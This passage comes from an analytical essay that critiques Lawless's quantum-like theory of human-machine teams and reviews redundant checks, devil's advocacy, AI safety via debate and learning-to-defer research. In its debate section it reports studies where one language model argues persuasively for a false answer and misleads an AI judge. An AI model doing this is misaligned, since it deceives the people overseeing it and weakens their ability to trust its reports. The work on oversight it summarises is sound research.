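Here Δ is the uncertainty in a quantity, and C is again a constant. Physicists "squeeze" a system when they reduce the uncertainty in one of two linked quantities and accept more in the other. In Lawless's version, a team squeezes its structure by choosing capable people whose roles fit together, which improves its performance. He often compares this to a hurricane, which is most powerful when its structure is tightest around the smallest eye. His favourite human example is the Hungarian football team of 1950 to 1956, whose players he calls ordinary individuals.

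Suppose C = 1 and a team cuts ΔSEP from 2 to 0.5. Under the approximate equality, ΔMEP must rise from about 0.5 to about 2. Under the inequality, ΔMEP must end up at 2 or more, but it need not rise, because it could have been 10 all along. The 2023 review describes the worst teams as those in which ΔSEP grows without limit while ΔMEP falls to zero. The inequality allows this but doesn't predict it, because it also allows a chaotic team to be uncertain in both.

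Neither form supports Lawless's conclusion, because Δ measures spread and he reads it as amount. Suppose one search crew covers 20 square kilometres on each of three days, and another covers 0, 5 and 25. The first crew has no spread and does twice the work of the second, which has a spread of about 11 and an average of 10. Maximum uncertainty about output would also be alarming in a team that flies passengers. Structure has the same problem, since a team that wastes exactly 40 percent of its effort every week has a high SEP but a ΔSEP of zero.

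The inequality also depends on a constant commutator, which two operators with finitely many possible results can't have unless C is zero. The diagonal entries of AB and BA have the same sum, so the diagonal of AB − BA adds up to zero, as in the example above. That would be impossible if every diagonal entry were the same non-zero number, as a non-zero constant commutator requires. Position and momentum can have a constant commutator because they have infinitely many possible values. Lawless and Sofge, however, describe people with two states, such as observing and acting. In a model like that, one quantity can be completely certain while the other still has only a limited spread.

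One could use operators with infinitely many values instead, but would have to specify them. The 2023 review assumes that operators for structure and output exist and don't commute, and it also assumes the trade-off. The hurricane example doesn't support the argument, because hurricanes obey classical physics. Air speeds up as it spirals inward for the same reason that a skater spins faster with folded arms. The eye's small size is also different from a small uncertainty about its size.

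Lawless extends the relation to time and energy as ΔE · Δt ≥ C, and predicts that a team that takes less time will use more energy. He tests this by comparing the number of days it takes to start a business in different countries with energy use per person. The number of days is a duration, but Δt in the equation is the uncertainty in a duration. As printed, the correlation is 0.53, which isn't statistically significant and is positive, whereas the prediction implies a negative correlation.

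### A circuit for debates

Lawless models debate without quantum theory, as an electrical circuit in which an argument swings back and forth and the audience provides resistance. The solutions for s in the equation Ls² + Rs + 1/C = 0 show how the swing changes over time, where L is inductance, R is resistance and C is now capacitance. With L and C set to 1 and no audience (R = 0), s = ±i and the argument never ends. He reads the solutions at R = 2 (both −1) as a compromise, and those at R = 3 (about −2.6 and −0.4) as a decision forced by the audience.

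His case again comes from Savannah River. Starting in 2005, the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission argued for nearly seven years over closing tanks of radioactive waste there. Then a citizens' board publicly demanded that they settle, and the closures resumed almost immediately.

According to the equation, however, a swing takes about 4.7 units of time to shrink to 5 percent of its starting size when R = 2, and about 8.3 when R = 3. Beyond a certain point, a more demanding audience should therefore slow the decision, so the circuit doesn't explain the story about the citizens' board.

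### What survives without quantum mathematics

The most useful part of the theory is its warning against judging a team by measuring its members separately. This warning requires no physics. Suppose a driver and a car meet 100 hazards, and exactly one of them has to steer each time. If both steer, their commands clash. If neither does, the car hits something. According to the records, the driver steered 50 times and the car steered 50 times.

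Those totals could come from a pair that always succeeded, with only one of them steering at each hazard, or from a pair that always failed, with both steering 50 times and both holding back 50 times. If their choices were unrelated, we would expect about 50 successes. Knowing the driver's average and the car's average more precisely would not distinguish these cases.

A joint log would separate them immediately. The papers go too far in repeatedly claiming that independent and identically distributed data can't, by definition, reconstruct an interdependent event. "Independent" here means that one observation doesn't affect the next, but two measurements within the same observation can still depend on each other. Records of a hundred separate hazards, each including both the driver's and the car's actions, would show the dependence between them. The Tempe investigators had a joint record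 of this kind in the car's logs and the cabin video.

In their editorial *An Entropy Approach to Interdependent Human–Machine Teams*, Lawless and Moskowitz (2025) apply the same reasoning to large language models, which use tensors (arrays of numbers). They conclude that such tools can't represent interdependence because a tensor product of two states isn't entangled. That is true of a product, but most tensors aren't products. The entangled state from earlier is itself an array, with the rows (1/√2, 0) and (0, 1/√2). Language models can represent dependence, whatever else they may lack as teammates.

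Classical measures of interdependence already exist, and Lawless and Sofge use one, the intraclass correlation:

ρ = (MSG − MSS) / (MSG + (n − 1) · MSS)

This ρ is unrelated to the one in the entropy formula. MSG measures how much groups differ from each other, MSS measures how much members differ within a group, and n is the number of members in each group. If MSG is 10, MSS is 2 and each group has four members, ρ is 8/16, or 0.5. Independent individuals give a value near zero, although Lawless and Sofge assign them −1. A value of −1 is possible only in groups of two. The perfect driver and car would score −1, since one steers exactly when the other doesn't. On their reading, this best possible division of labour would therefore count as independent individuals rather than a team.

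The idea of a limited energy budget also holds up in an ordinary sense. If an operator and an assistant have 80 working hours a week between them and use 20 for meetings and repairing misunderstandings, 60 remain for the job. Under the theory, teams should keep those 20 hours as low as possible, but some coordination improves the work enough to justify the time. Uber's car and its operator barely communicated, and an earlier alert would have helped a great deal. Lawless could reply that a badly fitting team has a high SEP however little it talks. Testing that would require a measure of SEP that isn't derived from how well the team performed.

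*Toward tunable advantages* also contains a classical model of interdependence. It treats each member as an oscillator with its own pace and its own rate of tiring, pushed by a leader and pulled by the others through coupling strengths that can help or hinder. One member's equation can't be solved without the others', which makes the members interdependent in a mathematical sense. The coupling strengths have a clear meaning, but the paper acknowledges that they would be very difficult to estimate in practice.

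Ira Moskowitz, a mathematician at the US Naval Research Laboratory who co-wrote several of these papers with Lawless, has also studied narrower questions. According to the 2023 review, he modelled how team members' skill affects their interdependence, and concluded that teams become more interdependent to raise the probability of reaching the correct answer. The 2025 editorial reports that his group studied decisions by several agents and found that channel capacity, the maximum rate at which information can pass reliably, depends on how the agents are combined.

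A simple case shows why the combination matters. Two detectors each report whether a patient has a tumour, and each is right 80 percent of the time, with unrelated errors. A doctor who sees both reports learns a good deal. But if half the patients have tumours and the screen shows only whether the detectors agree, the doctor learns nothing about the tumour, because the detectors agree equally often whether or not there is one. A designer can calculate this before building anything, and both the probability of a correct answer and the channel capacity have exact definitions. This makes this line of work a better starting point for engineering than SEP and MEP.

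### What would justify the quantum mathematics

Researchers in quantum cognition use quantum probability to describe human judgement without claiming that the brain is a quantum computer. So it would be unfair to dismiss Lawless's approach just because teams are too large and warm for physical quantum effects. Its merit depends on whether quantum probability can account well for data that ordinary probability handles badly.

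Order effects are one candidate for a test of the quantum approach. Suppose we ask 100 operators whether they trust a machine and whether they feel in control of it. When the question about trust comes first, 70 say they feel in control, and when it comes second, only 50 do. An ordinary explanation is that the first question changes what people think about. The standard quantum model also predicts that the number who give the same answer to both questions, either two yeses or two noes, should not depend on the order. Lawless and colleagues remark that their non-zero commutator could represent order effects in questionnaires, but they use it to derive the trade-off between SEP and MEP, which is much harder to test.

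The other candidate is a result that exceeds a classical limit. *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language* (Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 81 people chose good examples of the phrase "The Animal Acts". One set of options paired a horse or a bear with growling or whinnying. Three other sets introduced a tiger, a cat, snorting and meowing. The researchers scored each choice as +1 or −1, averaged the scores in each set, added three of the averages and subtracted the fourth. If all the choices came from a single joint distribution of preset answers, the total could not exceed 2, but it was 2.42 (p = 0.017). Quantum theory allows up to about 2.83.

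A simpler explanation of the same data is that people picked the animal and the sound together, and they know that tigers growl. They chose growling 31 percent of the time when the animals were a horse and a bear, and 86 percent when they were a tiger and a cat. The limit of 2 assumes that the options for the animal don't affect the choice of sound, but here they did. Aerts and colleagues answer that they mean entanglement of meaning, in which words behave differently in combination than alone. That is a reasonable description of language, but it doesn't rule out a classical account.

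They also ran the test on ChatGPT and Gemini. When they led the models through the questions step by step, both scored 4, the highest possible total and well above the quantum limit. In repeated runs, the totals were lower and closer to the human range. A score of 4 is hard to count as evidence for quantum structure, since ordinary entanglement can't produce it.

A strict test of a human-machine team would put the two members in separate rooms with no way to communicate. Each would get one of two questions, chosen at random, and neither one's answers could depend on what the other was asked. If their total were reliably above 2, no plan made beforehand could explain it. I would be astonished if an ordinary person and an ordinary computer managed this.

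### Pilots, countries, companies and mergers

Lawless supports the theory mostly with results from outside the laboratory, because he argues that laboratory studies remove interdependence. Many of these results are his own, and others are his reinterpretations of results that researchers obtained for different purposes.

Nearly every version of the argument cites a study of US Air Force pilots who flew simulated air combat in virtual reality in 1992. Flight training predicted who did well, but classroom education in combat manoeuvres had no relationship with performance. The reviews give no sample size. *The Symmetry of Interdependence* attributes the result to beliefs and actions being orthogonal, and writes their product as |B||A| cos 90° = 0. But zero correlation corresponds geometrically to a right angle, so the formula restates the finding without explaining it. People learn physical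 skills by practising them, and if the pilots had all taken similar courses, differences in education could hardly have predicted performance. The study, as described, also compared individual pilots, not teams.

The country studies give their sample sizes, and they are small.

| Study | Countries | Correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Lawless (2022) | 15 in the Middle East and North Africa | Patent ranking with human development, −0.81; with freedom, −0.60 (a low ranking is better) |
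| *The Symmetry of Interdependence* (2025) | 12, most of them in or near conflict | Human development with income per person, 0.92; with freedom, 0.92; with low corruption, 0.81 |
| *Toward tunable advantages* (2026) | About 10 large economies | Days to start a business with income per person, −0.75; innovation with freedom, 0.15 |

Rich countries tend to be freer, better educated, less corrupt and more inventive, and many theories predict this. The UN's development index already includes national income, so its correlation with income is partly built in. The last figure in the table shows that freedom and innovation were barely related among the large economies, which fits poorly with Lawless's view that freedom drives innovation by letting teams organise themselves. These studies also include no observations of teams.

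*The Symmetry of Interdependence* also compares free with unfree countries on five indices, adds up the advantages to get 28.39 and averages them to get 5.68. It then matches the average to the estimated ratio of Russian to Ukrainian soldiers killed, and the sum to the ratio of Hamas fighters to Israeli soldiers killed. The theory gives no reason to use an average for one war and a sum for the other.

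The comparison of Boeing with SpaceX has similar problems. The same paper gives Boeing's contracted income as $5.5 billion with 28,000 employees in 2024, and SpaceX's as $4.2 billion with 13,000 employees in 2022. SpaceX's contracted income per employee was about $323,000, 1.6 times Boeing's $196,000. But the figures come from different years, and the companies differ in age and size. The evidence that SpaceX was more interdependent is one engineer's impression that it felt like a frenzied graduate school, which could have been cited as evidence of disorder if SpaceX had failed.

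Lawless's equation for a team's power has this flexibility. It predicts that adding a member to a fully interdependent team increases the team's power, but it includes a factor z, which Lawless describes as unknown and which stands for such things as cultural resistance and the difficulty of the problem. Because z can be chosen freely, the equation can be made to fit SpaceX, Boeing or any other case.

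Lawless and colleagues use mergers as evidence that fit between teams is a matter of chance. Their recent papers put the success rate at about 50 percent and cite a Harvard Business Review article by Clayton Christensen and colleagues, but that article put the failure rate at 70 to 90 percent. Lawless and Sofge themselves wrote in 2014 that most mergers fail. Even a true rate of 50 percent wouldn't show randomness. If half of all merging companies had compatible computer systems and always succeeded, and the other half didn't and always failed, the rate would be 50 percent, but an engineer could predict every outcome by checking the systems.

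The best evidence about actual teams comes from Cummings, who studied 500 scientific teams and, according to Lawless, found that the best were highly interdependent. This fits the theory, but it could also be that scientists who work well together come to rely on each other more. The 2023 review calls Cummings's finding anecdotal. Lawless has also reported that large oil companies and armies with surplus staff perform worse, which he attributes to redundancy.

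### Teams that include machines

Very little of this evidence concerns machines. *The Symmetry of Interdependence* explicitly concentrates on human teams, because no science of interdependent thought and behaviour exists even for them. The cases that involve machines are illustrations, such as the Tempe crash. Lawless describes the crash as a failure of interdependence because the car detected something in the road and didn't alert its operator. His description is correct, but it doesn't require SEP or MEP.

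Despite this, the 2025 and 2026 papers conclude that the advantages of interdependence outweigh the risks of AI. Their data cover national income, corruption, patents, company revenue and war deaths. These data do not compare teams that use AI in different ways or measure whether people can correct an AI system that goes wrong, so they do not support the conclusion.

The F-16 fighter can take over when a hard turn makes its pilot lose consciousness. Lawless asks whether a machine should also be able to override a pilot who is trying to crash, as the Germanwings co-pilot did in 2015, and how much authority it should have when a human operator can no longer do the job. To answer these questions, a designer needs to know how often the machine would misjudge the pilot and how bad each kind of mistake would be, but Lawless's equations include neither.

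## Duplicate checks and opposing views

Lawless draws two rules from his theory. The first is that a team should have no more members than its job requires, because spare members weaken the interdependence among the rest. The second is that people facing uncertainty should hear opposing views before they decide. Human oversight often breaks the first rule on purpose by adding someone to repeat a check, such as a second pilot, a second signatory or a person watching a machine that usually works.

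### Oil companies and armies

Lawless (2019), in *The Interdependence of Autonomous Human-Machine Teams*, says the best size for a team is the smallest number of people who can complete its mission. His main evidence is a comparison of two oil companies. Lawless and Moskowitz (2015), in *Entropy of teamwork*, reported that Sinopec, a Chinese state company, used about 548,000 employees to produce 4.4 million barrels a day, while Exxon used about 82,000 to produce 5.3 million. Sinopec therefore used about eight times as many employees per barrel. Lawless (2017), in *The Physics of Teams*, attributed the gap to redundancy, which he thinks authoritarian governments encourage.

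The Sinopec figures look wrong. Sinopec's *2014 Annual Results Announcement* lists production of 480 million barrels of oil equivalent for the year, or about 1.3 million a day. PetroChina, another Chinese company, produced 4.07 million a day in 2015, according to Forbes figures in Oil & Gas 360's *Russian Companies Top the List*. Lawless and Moskowitz may have attributed PetroChina's numbers to Sinopec.

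Chinese oil companies may still employ far more people per barrel than Exxon, but many of those people don't pump oil. Leaders' *Sinopec Petrochemical Corporation (Sinopec)* lists refining, petrochemicals, pipelines and fuel sales among the company's businesses. Exxon refines oil too, but a company that pumps less and refines more will look overstaffed if we divide its whole workforce by the barrels it pumps. Labour was also cheaper in China, which gave managers a good reason to use more of it.

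Part of the result also follows from how Lawless measured redundancy. He defines redundant members as those beyond the minimum a job needs, but he didn't measure that minimum at either company. He inferred redundancy from employees per barrel, which is the inverse of productivity, so the more redundant company is less efficient by definition.

Lawless (2020), in *Quantum-Like Interdependence Theory Advances Autonomous Human–Machine Teams (A-HMTs)*, tried a different test on five American oil companies during the price crash of March 2020. He compared the fall in each share price since January with its fall on the day of the shock, adjusted for revenue per employee. He found an R² of 0.97, meaning that a straight-line relationship with one measure accounted for 97% of the variation in the other. But the fall since January presumably includes the fall on the day, so the two would tend to move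 together regardless of staffing.

In an initial sample of 12 countries, Lawless found that those with more economic freedom had fewer military personnel relative to GDP (r = −0.78). But economically free countries tend to be rich, and dividing by a large GDP makes any army look small. The sample also included North Korea, Pakistan and Israel, whose governments have reasons unrelated to duplicated work for keeping large armies.

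Lawless's larger study, of 22 countries, used ranks from the website Global Firepower, where 1 is the strongest, instead of counting soldiers. He describes dividing each rank by the country's population and then by its GDP per person. But his figure for China, 0.370, is its rank of 3 divided only by a GDP per person of 8.1 thousand dollars. On this measure, the United States scores 0.017 and Cuba 10.196. A high score therefore indicates a weak or poor country, not an overstaffed army.

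For each country, he then calculated how far its freedom score diverged from its military score, and how far its corruption score did:

F · ln(F/M) and C · ln(C/M)

Here F, C and M are the country's shares of the 22-country totals for freedom, corruption and the military score. Plotting one divergence against the other gave an R² of 0.926, but M appears in both. If all 22 countries were equally free and equally corrupt, F and C would both be 1/22 for every country, the two divergences would be identical, and R² would be 1. A high R² is therefore not evidence that freedom or corruption is related to the size of an army.

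Overstaffing can still do harm because extra people cost money and need coordinating, but the right number depends heavily on the work. *The Symmetry of Interdependence in Human–AI Teams* cites Hare, who found no benefit beyond six members, and Cummings, who found that scientific teams became more productive as they grew to as many as 13.

### When a second check helps

Engineers duplicate parts because any part can fail. Lawless blames Boeing's 737 Max accidents on single-minded decisions, but the accidents are also evidence against his rule on redundancy. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle between its wings and the oncoming air, but the software that could push its nose down relied on only one of them at a time. In 2018 and 2019, false readings from a single sensor triggered the software on two flights, and 346 people died. Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors.

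Lawless also likens redundancy to a violation of the no-cloning theorem, under which nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. But quantum engineers depend on redundancy in their error-correcting codes, which spread one unit of information across several entangled particles so that it survives an error in one of them.

How much a second check helps depends on whether the two checkers make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses a fault with probability p, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The probability that both miss it is:

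P(both miss) = p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

If two checkers each miss 10 percent of faults and their errors are independent, they jointly miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the joint figure rises by 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, to 5.5 percent. The result is the same if the second checker copies the first one's verdict half the time and checks independently the other half. Adding more checkers of this kind soon stops helping.

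| Number of checkers | Faults missed per 1,000 if independent | Faults missed per 1,000 if all share one verdict half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 55 |
| 3 | 1 | 50.5 |
| 10 | Almost none | 50 |

A less skilled checker can therefore be the better choice. Someone who misses 30 percent of faults for unrelated reasons would cut the joint misses to 30 per 1,000, compared with 55 for a more skilled colleague who tends to overlook the same things. However, independent checks also raise more false alarms. If two independent checkers each reject 5 percent of sound parts, and either can stop the line, the factory will reject almost 10 percent of them.

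The crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009, which Lawless and colleagues use to show that machines can be wrong, is also an example of correlated failure. The Airbus had three airspeed probes, which protected the crew if one broke, but ice crystals blocked all three at about the same time.

Separately written programs also tend to fail on the same cases. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 programmers independently write a program to the same specification, then ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some cases were hard for everybody. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that on one set of leaderboard questions, two models that were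 both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Asking one AI model to review another's code is therefore a weaker check than it would be if the models made unrelated errors.

Lawless suspects that spare team members become "featherbedders", people paid for work that nobody needs. Similarly, a checker who expects a colleague to catch mistakes may look less carefully. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean Back or Lean In?*, asked 42 people to inspect pictures of circuit boards and told half that a robot had already checked the boards. When the robot missed defects late in the task, that group found an average of 3.3 of them, while people working alone found 4.2. The second check had weakened, but it still caught most of the defects the robot had missed.

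If one careful checker misses 10 percent of problems, two independent checkers who loaf still do better as long as each misses less than about 32 percent (0.32 × 0.32 ≈ 0.1). That limit is much lower if the two tend to miss the same problems.

Even if the oil and army comparisons were sound, they would concern duplicated labour. If one person can carry a crate, a second is always wasted. A second check is useful only when the first one fails, so on most days it looks like waste. *The Symmetry of Interdependence* describes organisations run by rules as needing redundant personnel to enforce them, and a safety inspector would fit that description. An inspector adds nothing to output per employee until they find a problem. When Uber halved its test crews, it doubled the miles driven per operator but left nobody else in the car to notice that Rafaela Vasquez was looking down.

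Lawless could reply that if a team's mission includes surviving failures, the people who make that possible aren't redundant. That is reasonable, but his rule then gives a designer little guidance, because the designer must first decide which failures the team should survive.

### Three accidents at sea

Lawless's second rule has a better basis. In 2013, Lawless and colleagues drew on work by Harvey Smallman to argue that three naval accidents happened because crews had settled on one view too early. In all three, they wrote, the computers had the correct solution and people disregarded it. The official inquiries support this reading for one accident and partly support it for another, but offer little support for the third.

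On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's recordings showed the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members told the captain that it was descending and identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter. Lawless and colleagues describe the shootdown as a case of "emotional convergence". The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, similarly suggested that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data had played a major part.

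However, an officer warned that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain acknowledged the warning but fired anyway. The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats at the time, and the airliner was destroyed only about seven minutes after takeoff. An instrument that made it obvious that the aircraft was climbing would probably have helped more than further argument.

In February 2001, the submarine USS Greeneville surfaced under the Ehime Maru, a training ship for a Japanese fisheries school, and killed nine people. Lawless and colleagues wrongly call the ship a tour boat and say the command suppressed the crew's warnings, but the inquiries found that the crucial warning never reached the captain. A technician's display had placed a vessel about 4,000 yards away and closing. The technician didn't report it, and after the captain looked through the periscope and saw nothing,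 the technician moved the vessel's estimated position farther away. The NTSB blamed poor communication among the senior members of the team and the captain's decision to surface in an emergency manoeuvre. Civilian visitors were crowding the control room.

The technician changed his own evidence to fit the captain's view, which was a sort of premature agreement. He only needed to read out a number, though, and nobody needed to argue the opposite case. The 2013 paper mentions a similar flaw in a 2011 drone strike in Afghanistan. A Predator killed a US Marine and a Navy medic, although analysts in Indiana had doubts that never reached the people controlling the strike.

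The third accident fits the theory worst. In March 2009, the submarine USS Hartford collided with the USS New Orleans in the Strait of Hormuz. Lawless and colleagues attribute this to "relaxation convergence", with crew members asleep at their posts and the commander and navigator absent. The Navy's investigation did find lax watchkeeping and weak leadership. But an inattentive crew hasn't agreed on a view of the situation, and adding a second person to check decisions doesn't help if that person is also asleep. Counting inattention as convergence would also make the term cover almost any human error.

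Lawless also compares citizens' boards at US nuclear waste cleanup sites. The Department of Energy set up the boards and let them choose between majority votes and consensus. Lawless and Moskowitz report that four of the five boards that used majority votes accepted the department's scientific advice on running a waste repository, while three of the four that sought consensus rejected it. With only nine boards, a split this uneven would happen by chance about one time in five. Accepting the department's advice is also an odd measure of success, because the theory values outsiders who challenge such advice.

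Lawless quotes evaluators who said that members of the consensus board at Hanford made personal attacks on each other, while the board at Savannah River, which voted, had a strong sense of camaraderie. This is evidence from only two boards, but voting could plausibly explain the difference, because members who can settle a disagreement by vote don't have to keep pressing each other until everyone agrees.

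### Devil's advocates and second opinions

A group can guard against premature agreement by appointing a devil's advocate, who argues against the group's preferred choice. *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (Schwenk, 1990) combined earlier experiments and found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on a single expert recommendation.

Sincere disagreement seems to work better than assigned disagreement. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone was assigned to dissent. The sincere dissenter stimulated more and better solutions than any of the three versions of the devil's advocate tested. People may find it easier to dismiss an objection if they know the person was told to object.

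Schulz-Hardt and colleagues showed in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006) that dissent can help a group even when the dissenter is wrong. They gave groups of three a hiring decision and divided the relevant facts among the members, so that nobody could identify the best candidate alone. Groups whose members began with different preferences found the best candidate more often than groups that began in agreement, even when no member had favoured that candidate at the start. Members who disagreed talked longer and brought out more of the facts that only one of them knew.

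Opposing views can also lead people to abandon correct decisions. Suppose an AI system recommends one of two options in each of 100 cases and is right in 90. A devil's advocate challenges every recommendation, and the operator abandons half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the right ones. The operator corrects five errors but introduces nine, so the number of correct decisions falls from 90 to 86. If the system had been right in only 60 cases, the operator would have corrected 20 errors and introduced six at the same rates, and the number of correct decisions would have risen to 74.

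When 90 percent of recommendations are right, the advocate must be more than nine times as effective against wrong recommendations as against right ones to be worth having. This supports Lawless and colleagues' advice to save argument for uncertain problems, and it gives designers a ratio to measure.

Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, found this trade-off in experiments on AI-assisted decisions. When people always saw a second opinion next to the AI's recommendation, they relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but also less when it was right. Letting people ask for the second opinion could reduce over-reliance without causing under-reliance. But this only helps people who know when to be doubtful. The crew of the Vincennes, for example, would probably not have asked for a second opinion.

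### AI systems that argue before a judge

In 2013, Lawless and colleagues wrote that no known method could compute alternative viewpoints. Language models can now do this, arguing either side of almost any question on request. *A Thermodynamics of Teams* (Lawless, Moskowitz and colleagues, 2015) concluded that robust intelligence requires two opposing teams and a third, neutral group free to side with either. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) independently proposed a similar arrangement in *AI Safety via Debate*, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges. They hoped that a judge who couldn't answer a hard question might still be able to tell which side argued better, because it should be harder to defend a lie than to expose one.

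The first tests with people were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish et al., 2022), people who were given written arguments for two competing answers did no better than people who saw no arguments.

Longer debates worked better. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) tested debates between people about a story that the judge couldn't read in full. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after talking to a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when they had neither the story nor any arguments.

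In these experiments, debaters could quote the story, and in Khan's version a program marked each quotation that appeared in the text, so the judge could trust some of the evidence without trusting either debater. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, used AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate generally worked better than a single consultant, but it clearly improved on the judge answering alone only when the debaters had information the judge lacked.

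In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) chose two subjects on which people already had strong opinions, COVID-19 and climate change. Human judges were 4 to 10 percent more accurate after hearing two AI systems argue than after talking to one. Judges with mainstream views gained the most, though debate also helped sceptics. This is encouraging for oversight, because real supervisors have opinions too. But a single adviser who may be arguing for a falsehood is a weak baseline, and debate could improve on it while still leaving people worse off than a reliable reference book would.

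Other results from 2025 show how debate goes wrong. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna had one model give a true answer and another argue for a false one, and found that an AI judge could confidently choose the false answer. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen asked debating models to estimate their own chances of winning. The average estimate rose from 73 percent to 83 percent by the final round, although the two sides' chances can average at most 50 percent. A judge should therefore ignore how confident a debater sounds.

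Models that discuss a question can also agree too early, which debate is meant to prevent. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that discussion sometimes lowered a group's accuracy, as models gave up correct answers after reading a peer's faulty reasoning. Assigning the models opposite sides would keep them from agreeing, but it wouldn't give them different knowledge. If both have learned the same false claim, neither will challenge it, and the debate won't reveal the error to the judge.

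Debate improves on the judge's own decision only if the true side convinces the judge more often than the judge would have been right alone. That depends mostly on what the judge can check. Suppose the agent working for the chief executive who can't read code proposes restructuring the login module. If a second agent argued that the change was dangerous and the first replied at length that it wasn't, she would have no good way to choose. But if the second agent runs a test in which 1,000 people log in at once and 40 fail, she can see the result herself.

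## Passing a decision to the other party when unsure

Getting a second opinion on every decision takes a lot of work, and most decisions don't need one. Deferral takes less work because the machine decides the cases it handles well and passes only the others to a person. This is difficult because the machine must sort the cases before anyone knows the right answers.

### When to ask

Suppose a bank's software decides whether card payments are fraudulent, and can pass any payment to an analyst. Let c be the probability that the software's verdict is right, h the analyst's error rate, L the cost of a wrong verdict and k the cost of asking. If the software decides, the expected cost is (1 − c)L. If it asks, the expected cost is hL + k. It should therefore defer when

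(1 − c)L > hL + k, or equivalently c < 1 − h − k/L

Suppose a wrong verdict carries a penalty of 1, asking the analyst carries a penalty of 0.03, and the analyst is wrong 12 percent of the time. The software then decides alone when its confidence is above 1 − 0.12 − 0.03, or 85 percent. At 80 percent confidence, the expected penalty is 0.20 for deciding alone and 0.15 for asking, so the software asks. At 90 percent, the expected penalty for deciding alone falls to 0.10, so it doesn't ask.

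The 12 percent has to be the analyst's error rate on the payments passed to them, which may be harder than average. If the analyst gets 30 percent of those wrong, the threshold drops to 67 percent.

A single threshold also assumes that all errors cost the same. Suppose missing a fraud costs 10 and blocking an honest customer costs 1. If the software is 92 percent sure that a payment is honest, letting it through has an expected cost of 0.08 × 10, or 0.80. Asking an analyst, even one who is wrong 12 percent of the time in either direction, has an expected cost of about 0.24, so the software should ask although its confidence is well above 85 percent.

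Finally, the rule needs calibrated confidence, meaning that stated confidence matches how often the judgment is right. Suppose the software reports 95 percent confidence for payments to new online shops but is right only 75 percent of the time. If each error again costs 1, the expected cost of letting the software decide is 0.25, compared with 0.15 for asking. The software never defers these payments because its stated confidence is above the 85 percent threshold, so the bank loses an average of 0.10 more per payment than if it had asked.

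A check of average calibration could miss this. If new shops account for a fifth of the verdicts stated at 95 percent, and the software is always right about the other shops, exactly 95 percent of all those verdicts are right.

### From character readers to learned deferral

C. K. Chow worked out an early version of this rule for machines that read printed characters, in papers from 1957 and 1970. A machine should reject a character and leave it for someone else when the probability that its best guess is correct falls below a threshold set by the penalties for rejection and error. Chow gave every rejection the same penalty, so the rule didn't separately account for the abilities of whoever handled the rejected characters.

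In 1999, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research applied similar reasoning to mixed-initiative systems, in which either the person or the program can take the next step. His program LookOut read an email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. If the probability was high, LookOut drafted the appointment. If it was in the middle range, LookOut asked the user first, and if it was low, LookOut did nothing. Asking had a drawback here too, because it interrupted the user.

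Later researchers trained the machine specifically to work with a person. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) credit Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) with the founding versions of "learning to defer", which train the predictor and the deferral rule together.

Training a model to work with a person can produce a different model from training it to work alone. Suppose half the bank's payments are domestic and half foreign, and the analyst is right about 95 percent of the domestic ones and 60 percent of the foreign ones. A general model is right 80 percent of the time on both, while a specialised model is right on 55 percent of domestic payments and 90 percent of foreign ones. The general model is better alone, with 80 percent accuracy overall against 72.5 percent. But if the analyst takes all the domestic payments, the pair is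 right 87.5 percent of the time with the general model and 92.5 percent with the specialised one. The bank then depends heavily on its analyst, because the specialised model is barely better than chance on domestic payments.

According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most of this research studies one model and one person, with the rule for passing decisions learned from recorded data before the system goes into use. Such a rule fits the analyst in the records, who may have been less busy or more alert than the one on duty.

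### Busy, tired and changing experts

Saketos and colleagues added a queue to the problem, so the cost of asking includes the delay that one more case causes for later ones. The best threshold therefore falls as the queue grows. In the bank, if each payment already waiting adds 0.02 to the cost of asking, the threshold drops from 85 percent with an empty queue to 75 percent with five payments waiting. When the queue is full, the software decides everything itself. A wave of fraud would therefore reduce human review when the software's verdicts were more likely to be wrong.

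*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models the person's accuracy as depending on how much work they have already done. If the analyst's error rate rises from 12 to 25 percent during a shift, the bank's threshold should fall from 85 to 72 percent. The method also sets upper and lower limits on the person's workload. A lower limit could help with the loss of practice that worried Bainbridge, though it means giving the person some cases the machine would handle better. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) studies experts whose accuracy changes over time.

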